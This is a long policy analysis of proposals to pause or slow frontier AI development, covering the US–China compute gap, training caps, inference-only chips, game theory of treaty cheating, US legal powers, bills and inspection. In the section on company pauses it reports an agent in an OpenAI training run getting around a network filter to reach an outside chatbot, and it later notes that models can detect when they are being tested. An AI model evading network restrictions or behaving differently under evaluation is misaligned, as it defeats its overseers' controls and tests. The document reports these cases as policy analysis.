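The third possibility is that the United States misjudges the gap and accidentally lets China pull ahead. Its compute advantage would help it recover. If the two countries drew level and the American laboratory returned to full speed, it would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month and could rebuild a six-month lead in about seven months. This works only if Washington notices in time, because the 1.9 figure applies to equally capable models, and a Chinese laboratory with better models would also have better artificial researchers. Chinese companies might also stop publishing their best work once they were ahead, which could make the gap hardest to measure when the United States most needed an accurate measurement.

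Bauschard adds that the advantage itself creates a danger, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed US companies were close to human-level AI. Slower American research should make Beijing's fear less urgent, but the chip restrictions that Amodei wants alongside a slowdown could have the opposite effect.

### How much slowing the lead would pay for

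The most direct way to slow down is to cap research compute, and ChinaTalk concludes that this would take away a chunk of the US lead but probably not all of it. The article uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, which by itself should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Halving the American laboratories' compute would therefore shorten the lead by about three months, and cutting it by three-quarters would shorten it by six and a half, nearly the whole lead that Epoch measures. On these figures, the United States could apparently halve that compute and stay ahead, but a much deeper cut would put the lead at risk unless Chinese progress also slowed because there was less American work to learn from.

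Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs, partly because governments might regulate badly. Their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* would first set thresholds at which automated research becomes dangerous, and only then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading existing AI.

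Waiting periods would use up less of the lead. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for research, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it stayed in force throughout. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is a little low. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges. They suggest that the delays from the measures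 now on offer would fit within a seven-month lead, largely because those measures don't slow AI development very much.

Parrack's argument does not support a full halt. More chips speed up American research only if that research continues. If American laboratories did no frontier research at all, the deployment ratio would rise only from 17 to 1 to 18 to 1, while their models stopped improving and China's continued to improve. The United States would have more copies of better models until it lost its lead. Its many outdated models might then be little use against a smaller number that could find vulnerabilities they miss. A halt of a few months might be survivable, particularly if companies kept buying chips and could resume research quickly. An open-ended halt by the United States alone would need some other justification.

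The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States can't slow down for long enough to be safe without losing its lead. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead. His group would pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. They would have American companies resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the companies could without losing.

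## The case for a pause by agreement with China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide halt led by the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers and enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else. According to ChinaTalk, the United States may not need an agreement to regulate AI, but the slowdown it discusses is fairly modest, while Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

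### A ban on large training runs

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants nobody to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until it can be made safe. Under their proposed agreement, anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and larger runs would be illegal.

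The proposed limit goes much further than freezing AI at today's frontier. A 90-day training run on 100,000 H100s, at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would use 300 times the permitted compute. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted amount. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another at that scale. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the current approach to driving toward a cliff edge in fog.

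To enforce the limit, governments would gather AI chips into monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster of the largest legal size couldn't get far past the limit in secret. But it could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so it could carry out some runs that require approval without getting it. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, power use and intelligence work, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. If tracking failed, they could stop production, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers feasible because so few companies make the essential parts.

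Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the 16 chips could do in about ten weeks what had taken five years. The estimate comes from a period of unrestricted research, and progress would probably be slower if nobody could run large experiments. But even at half that speed, the limit would not last decades, so the agreement also restricts research.

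*Article VIII* of the institute's draft treaty, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, would restrict research on many subjects, including better methods of creating frontier models, ways to train across many sites or on consumer hardware, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. It also covers some improvements that would make AI cheaper to use, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of preserving the benefits of existing models. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but in his talk Scher called it one of the plan's weak points. A new training method can fit in a notebook, and inspectors could not detect it through something like electricity use.

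The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. Members would deny chips and chipmaking machines to countries that hadn't joined, and could respond to violations by imposing sanctions or, eventually, by disrupting the offending project. The restrictions would end when alignment researchers had a several-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve. The authors acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and would expose sensitive information to inspectors.

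Delay could also make the agreement more intrusive. The agreement lets people run existing models because its authors, writing about the AI of 2025, did not consider those models catastrophically dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that if catastrophically dangerous models existed, governments would have to monitor inference too, including on any small cluster able to run them. Scher and colleagues say that models able to automate much of AI research would also require controls on inference. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026, so an agreement adopted now might already need those controls.

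### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Three of them, the Berkeley economist Barry Eichengreen, statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday, described it for a wider audience in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Under the proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead.

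Such chips are possible because training needs operations that inference doesn't. To answer a question, a model passes data through its weights in one direction. Training also needs a pass in the other direction, to calculate how each weight should change, and then a way to write the new values. A designer can restrict these extra operations, or go further and build an approved model's weights permanently into the circuits. Chips with built-in weights already exist, but few companies want them because they go out of date when the next model appears, a drawback that a pause would remove.

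Producing enough inference-only chips would take time. Until then, governments would have to register the chips that can train models and check that nobody was using them for training. They would then phase those chips out, perhaps keeping some in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research. Fithian told Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*) that training OpenAI's Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Anyone breaking the agreement would have to spend months hiding a project of that size or passing it off as something else.

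The phase-out would deal with the overhang better than a ban on training alone, because developers would not accumulate training chips to use when the pause ended. But it would have to be quick. If training became three times as efficient each year, governments would have to retire two-thirds of the remaining training chips every year to keep the world's effective training capacity from growing. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that the pause would last a decade or more only if training efficiency didn't improve too quickly.

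A harder problem is that modern training includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and software then adjusts its weights to make the successful ones more likely. A cheat could generate the attempts on inference-only chips and would then need to hide far fewer training chips, just enough to make the adjustments. Holliday's suggestion that the new chips run only approved models would largely prevent this, since each adjustment changes the model and the changed version would not be approved.

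The English version of the article, in Mint, cautions that governments would need a fairly complete count of existing chips, and that companies already holding frontier models could become privileged monopolists. The plan also depends on both the United States and China taking part. Holliday told Nautilus that the group had studied only the case in which each country wants to pause if it can be confident that the other is doing so, though he thinks a temporary US pause might get China interested.

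### When cheating pays

Both designs leave each government with a reason to cheat, because it could take the lead by training in secret while the other waits. Eichengreen and his co-authors reply in Mint that the two governments are playing a repeated game, in which a government can lose more than it gains by breaking the agreement.

Suppose that in each period a government gets R if both keep the pause, P if both race, and T if it cheats while the other keeps the pause, with T greater than R and R greater than P. Each government keeps the pause until it discovers cheating, and then races for good. The weight *d*, between 0 and 1, is how much a government values the next period compared with this one. If nobody notices the cheating for *k* periods, the two choices are worth:

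keeping the pause: R / (1 − d)

cheating: [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d)

Keeping the pause is at least as good when

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The minimum *d* then depends on how long the cheating stays hidden:

| Periods before discovery (*k*) | Minimum *d* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Faster detection therefore lets less patient governments keep an agreement. Patience here includes confidence that the agreement will survive. If a government gives next year a weight of 0.95 but sees a 20 percent chance each year that a new president will cancel the deal, its effective *d* is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. That is too low to sustain the agreement if cheating can stay hidden for three years.

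A fixed end date makes an agreed pause harder to sustain. In the last period, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Expecting this, each has a reason to cheat in the period before, and so on back to the start. Governments may not reason that far ahead, but the risk is a reason to tie the end of a pause to safety conditions rather than a date, as Scher and colleagues do.

The condition also shows only that restraint can last. If each government expects the other to race, racing is still the best response for both, and the model doesn't show how they would move from racing to restraint. It also leaves out mistakes, though a government that wrongly thought the other was cheating would start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

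T, the payoff from cheating, also depends on whether the cheat can control what it builds. Suppose cheating has an 80 percent chance of bringing the usual 5 and a 20 percent chance of a disaster worth −10. Cheating is then worth 2 on average, less than the 3 from restraint, so neither government is tempted. Leaders who take the danger seriously therefore need much less policing than leaders who, like Trump, call the warnings a hoax.

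Timing can also affect whether rivals pause and whether a pause reduces risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic study of rival AI firms, two equally advanced firms both pause while their capabilities are not too far above what is safe, and race beyond that point. Governments might face the same incentives. In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an early 12-month pause lowers the total risk because the developer resumes with more compute and spends less time at dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk because people spend the year living with a more dangerous model. This result assumes that faster progress doesn't add disproportionately to the danger, which people who worry about an overhang dispute.

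Perhaps the most important omission is that the victim of cheating may be unable to respond. The threat to resume the race deters cheating only if the victim can still catch up when it finds out. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time it would have to detect the cheating. In his example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to draw level.

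In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months even while both countries are pausing. A follower that broke the agreement after two years would therefore need only 5.74 months to reach the frozen frontier. The other country would have less time to react and would need more monitoring to deter the attempt. Eventually the monitoring would cost more than the pause was worth. This happens after 18.9 months in the basic case, but the date moves a lot if the assumptions change:

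| Assumption | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

These dates are only illustrations, since Gan assumed the payoffs and most of the other inputs, but they still count against long pauses. In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", as Gan describes it, the two countries pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, which is about twice as long as any pause in the table. But the time to respond shrinks in Gan's model because compute keeps growing, and the hardwired pause would directly limit that growth. Scher and colleagues, who would allow existing chips and continued chip production, concede that a determined country might be able to break out quickly.

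### What Beijing has said and what the two governments discuss

Beijing responded to the American calls for a slowdown in September without saying whether China would slow down. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called for all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively and warned that confrontation would hamper AI governance.

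The experts Qi quotes in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, were blunter and regarded both Amodei's plea to slow down and Johnson's refusal of a moratorium as attempts to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said of the American companies that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, complained of American zero-sum thinking but also said the major economies needed to coordinate.

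A party newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so their comments are weak evidence of what Xi Jinping would sign. Still, their suspicion has some basis, because Amodei designed his plan to preserve the American lead. The US has not offered China a halt on equal terms, so China has not had to accept or refuse one.

The two governments were already talking about AI by then. Their teams discussed it during trade consultations in September, in talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dialogue Trump and Xi set up later that month covers AI's benefits as well as its risks. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said warnings about serious incidents would go through a direct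 channel, and that he expected the two countries to compare methods of "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

Xi has gone a little further in public. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By early December the governments had announced, as results, the dialogue, plans for the warning channel and the unwritten understanding about military decisions. They had announced no limits on training, no inspections and no counts of each other's chips.

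That is far short of a pause, but it resembles the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, which begins with confidence-building and transparency and adds restrictions later. A working warning channel would also help with false alarms, because a government that saw something suspicious could ask about it before resuming the race. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and self-interest, but the talks so far have not required them to do that.

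### Permanent second place

The main objection to a mutual pause is that it would freeze China behind the United States. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) accept that China would never agree to a deal that kept it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or restricting trade, to bring China to a mutual agreement. The obvious things to restrict are chips and the machines that make them, because China would find these hardest to replace.

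The repeated game shows what such a threat could achieve. Suppose that the value of the pause to China falls from 3 to 2 because China would be frozen in second place, and that the threat lowers the value of a race from 1 to 0 because China would have to race with less equipment.

| China's situation | T | R | P | Minimum *d* when *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on equal terms | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.79 |
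| Pause in second place | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Pause in second place, with restricted trade if it refuses | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.84 |

The threat makes up part of the difference. It would matter even more if Beijing expected to win the race, because P would then be greater than R. China would refuse the deal, however patient it was, unless the threat brought P back below R. Qi's article cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. A government that believed this figure and expected the gap to close would see little reason to stop now.

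The threat works only if Washington is willing to withhold the punishment if China agrees. Restrictions that stay in place whatever Beijing does slow China down but give it no reason to sign. The United States already limits chip sales, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that it would restrict sales of advanced AI chips, according to Rediff. It still allows some sales, including Nvidia's H200 under license, VOA reports, so it has something to take away. But it would also need something to offer, and more training chips would help China break the agreement later. Inference-only chips might be a better reward, since China could use them to run existing models throughout a pause.

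China could retaliate, too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking needs, and a threat to its trade would seem to confirm what the Global Times' experts already believe. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) mentions harsher options if either country refused inspections, including sabotage of key suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. It also warns that retaliatory sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict, which is a good reason to try other options first.

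Choussat and Khoja's main reply to the objection is that China has its own reasons to want a pause. Mass unemployment, rogue agents and terrorists armed by AI would harm both countries, wherever the models came from. If the United States slowed down at home and offered mutual inspections, they think China would have a strong incentive to accept. Inspectors from each country would work inside the other's laboratories, with access to code and internal messages. Choussat and Khoja argue that this would expose few additional secrets, because states can already steal so many. China's leaders would probably agree only after a serious accident, or if they came to fear one. Until then, they may prefer to keep developing a dangerous technology from second place rather than accept a pause that could leave them there permanently.

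Staying in second place might also hurt China less than it seems. During a pause, Chinese companies could keep using existing models in factories and services, where China is strong. And if Parrack is right that greater compute will make American research much faster, China would fall further behind in a race, while a pause would keep it only a few months behind. But Beijing would have to believe that forecast, and its newspapers are telling readers the opposite.

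The most direct answer is to let China catch up before the freeze. The American companies would stop first, and the agreement would take full effect when the best Chinese models matched theirs. Washington would have to give up the lead that Trump and Bessent consider essential, though Scher and colleagues already count losing it as a drawback of their plan. Washington would also have to trust China to stop once its models caught up.

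Equality would also make the agreement harder to police. *AI breakout time* notes that stronger models speed up the development of their successors, so a violator needs less time to go beyond a pause that begins at a higher level. If China had more capable models than it does today, it would start any breakout from a better position. More compute would have a similar effect. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

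## Whether the US government could stop its own AI companies

Washington would have to enforce a pause on its own companies whether it acted alone or by agreement with China. In June 2026 the Trump administration showed how quickly it can act against one of them. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026).

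The order stopped people from using finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones. A pause would do the reverse, and the president has much weaker legal grounds for stopping a training run.

### Powers the president already has

Commerce relied on export-control law, which lets it require a license for sending certain goods and technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt is a release, since the user never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that distillation uses a model's answers to copy much of what it can do. But its rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an engineer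 with enough time can reconstruct the source code from it. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the order.

Training fits this law even less well, because a company that trains a model in Texas and keeps the weights there sends nothing abroad. Commerce's strongest authority would be over foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving them the weights is probably a release of technology. Barring those employees could badly slow a laboratory that depends on them, but their American colleagues could continue the work.

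The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, lets a president restrict foreign transactions and dealings in property that foreigners have an interest in. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Chinese theft of American models might qualify, but an American model escaping from an American data center would hardly qualify. The act also exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. Harvard Law Review considers the act an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

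The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, gives the president broad authority over private industry for national defense. President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an executive order that Trump later rescinded. A government enforcing a pause would need that information. The act's powers to compel production are less useful, and an analysis in Lawfare describes them as "designed for steel mills and tank factories". They let a president put defense orders first and allocate scarce materials. A president could try to direct chips or electricity away from training, but a court would have to accept that leaving chips idle promotes the national defense. Congress must also renew the act periodically, and the latest extension that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) mentions ran only through September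 2026.

In practice, the administration can get more from the companies than these laws would let it demand. A June 2 executive order set up a nominally voluntary review of new models before release, backed by the threat of immediate export controls, according to HSF Kramer (2026). OpenAI accepted the restricted release of GPT-5.6 but warned that such oversight should not become permanent. Commerce sent the June letter without consulting other agencies, and S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress it didn't have to consult them.

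A president could probably get the companies to halt for a few weeks by asking firmly. A year-long halt would cost them enough that they would sue, and they would have good arguments. But the current president opposes a pause.

### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Several bills would give the government clearer authority, though only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would order a general halt.

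| Bill | What it could stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm | During an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development of the most advanced AI | Until a new federal department has safety rules in place; permanently for superintelligence |
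| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Construction of new data centers | Until Congress passes a law on AI's dangers |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed bill and has sponsors from both parties. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about a third of the compute in a 90-day run on 100,000 H100s. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development after finding that it poses a present or impending risk of a catastrophe. The summary defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the suspension.

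This procedure suits an emergency better than a pause. A pause is meant to stop models that nobody has trained yet, and a secretary would have trouble proving that a model that doesn't exist presents an imminent risk. Each 90-day renewal would need a new finding. The bill would also forbid federal officials to use any other means to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a president who wanted to improvise with export law could have less freedom than he has now.

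Violators of an emergency order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing in the first half of 2026, so a company that expected to win the race might pay the fines rather than comply. The bill would also make willful violations a crime, which would probably deter executives more than fines would.

The AI Kill Switch Act is also an emergency measure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to act against dangerous systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Companies would have to maintain the means to slow down or shut off their models. The data center bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would limit future computing power but still let developers train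 models in their existing data centers.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. Companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and have to give regulators access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could destroy a company's technology. The bill would also outlaw what Casar calls "AI building AI".

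Its definition of superintelligence would cause trouble. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already qualify, although Casar has promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the president and Senate set up the new department. A president who disliked the law could appoint people to write weak rules and end the pause within months.

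The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Trump's losses in the midterms may help them, but he could still veto a pause, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

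States are unlikely to stop frontier AI training themselves. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups these with state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Such rules could help a state learn that a company was training a dangerous model, but requiring disclosure doesn't give the state power to stop the training. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from adding new duties in these areas. If a state did ban training, companies would probably just move it to another state.

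### Promises and agreements among companies

Trump has preferred promises to legislation. On September 29, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits training, and a company that abandoned the accord would break no law. The auditor could be useful if a pause came later, because someone outside the company would already know where its records were, but a company that left the accord could also dismiss its auditor.

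Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, which could prevent the companies from agreeing on a pause among themselves. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They say the companies made an illegal deal when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that slower progress reduces the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but they argue that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

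The plaintiffs have a strong precedent for that principle. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that they could refuse to compete on price because competition would endanger public safety. The facts of the plaintiffs' own case look weaker, because public praise for an essay isn't obviously an agreement and the executives did not announce how much any company would slow down. A real pause would need dates and compute limits, and a pact that included them would be easier to challenge.

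Amodei saw the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin safety work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That is true of work a company does alone, but companies that agreed on a joint limit could still face private lawsuits like this one, even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute. The Defense Production Act offers a better route because it gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defense. That part of the act does not expire with the rest. A statute ordering each company to stop would avoid the antitrust problem altogether, since the companies would not need an agreement.

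Smaller developers complain that any freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that under an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a private slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of laboratories that already have the most compute, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former federal trade commissioner, fears that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

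Their complaint is valid for a freeze that stops every company where it stands. But under a pause that stops only work beyond today's frontier, Bellamy's institute could keep training until it caught up with OpenAI, while OpenAI could not advance. Six months of that would help a follower more than six months of open competition. The leaders would still keep their customers and larger chip stocks, and no newcomer could win by building something better than everyone else. These disadvantages for newcomers are real but much smaller than the one Frosst describes, and they grow with the length of the pause.

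### What the companies stopped in 2026

Both leading companies have halted some of their own work this year, mostly after their models got into systems they weren't supposed to reach. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in new safeguards. The pause, as worded, allowed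 it to keep working with weaker models.

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber evaluations run by outside parties and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It postponed pretraining for six weeks but let smaller research runs continue.

These episodes show that a developer can stop a large run quickly and restart it later, but they are poor evidence that anyone else could verify a pause. The companies decided what counted as paused work and announced the pauses themselves, and a company can move chips from a paused run to another job the same day. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Altman pledged to match it. Those evaluators could confirm a pause only if they saw the schedules for all the company's chips.

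### What an inspector could see

A law would give inspectors a right of entry, which makes a domestic pause far easier to police than an international one. They could demand records, question employees under oath and prosecute people who lied. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed outside assessors access to the largest developers' records, staff and systems, according to the bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Permanent inspectors also have a precedent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalog of 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research, notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

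Data centers are the easiest thing to check. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of servers and cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them needs around 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. Utilities, builders and chip suppliers all have records of such a place. (Sites that nobody has declared are a separate problem.)

To find out whether a large training run is under way, an inspector would need the company's job schedules and code, or equipment that monitors the chips. Power draw and memory traffic can help distinguish training from inference, but not cleanly, because reinforcement learning uses a great deal of inference. Scher says that methods for checking how chips are used still need substantial research. Inside the United States, an inspector wouldn't have to rely on these methods, because employees could report violations. A run on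 100,000 chips for three months involves many engineers, and a company would have trouble persuading all of them to take part in a crime and keep quiet. More than 1,300 people from the industry signed the July letter asking for ways to slow down, so some would probably report a violation willingly. The government could also pay them, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects.

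A company might try to stay below a training threshold by dividing one large run into several smaller ones. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by adding the compute used in any later substantial modification to that of the original run. An inspector would therefore have to trace where a model's weights came from as well as how long the latest run took.

It is much harder to see what a company uses its finished models for. An engineer may ask Claude to fix a billing program and then to improve a training method, and the same model does both on the same chips. Software could screen requests for banned research, much as companies already screen them for other forbidden uses. Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but it would not be easy to prove to an outsider that the software had screened every request, and users could disguise their requests. Amodei's proposed waiting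 period of 60 to 90 days restricts this kind of model use, so in that respect it would be harder to police than a ban on large training runs, even though it is a milder measure.

Research is the hardest part to detect. Scher cites a study of the methods used in two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, for around half of the innovations. At 40 percent of peak speed, eight H100s could do that much computation in less than four days. No known method would reliably find every cluster of that size. But some of the most important improvements behave differently at large scale, so a researcher would eventually need a bigger, more visible experiment to confirm one.

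Scher guesses that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort spent on it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on human researchers being scarce and afraid of prison. If AI systems take over most of the work, a secret project would need few people, so few could inform on it. An inspector could also test a company's models for unexplained gains in ability, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a result could justify only a closer look.

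All this matters more the longer the pause lasts. During a six-month halt, the government could ignore small experiments and watch the large training runs. Over several years, it could not ignore the small experiments, because the methods found in them would accumulate.

### Moving the training abroad

A company facing a US halt might train its next model in another country. Congress can prevent this fairly easily by writing the law to cover companies wherever they train. The FRONTIER Act defines a developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model, so OpenAI would still be covered if it used a data center in the Gulf. US courts would also still have jurisdiction over American executives.

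Sending chips or weights overseas is an export in the ordinary sense, so export controls are also stronger against it than against training at home. But in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled technologies and capped chip exports by country. Commerce could still require a license for a particular company's weights by sending another letter like the one in June. That would not stop a foreign subsidiary from training a new model from scratch with chips already abroad, unless the law covered subsidiaries too.

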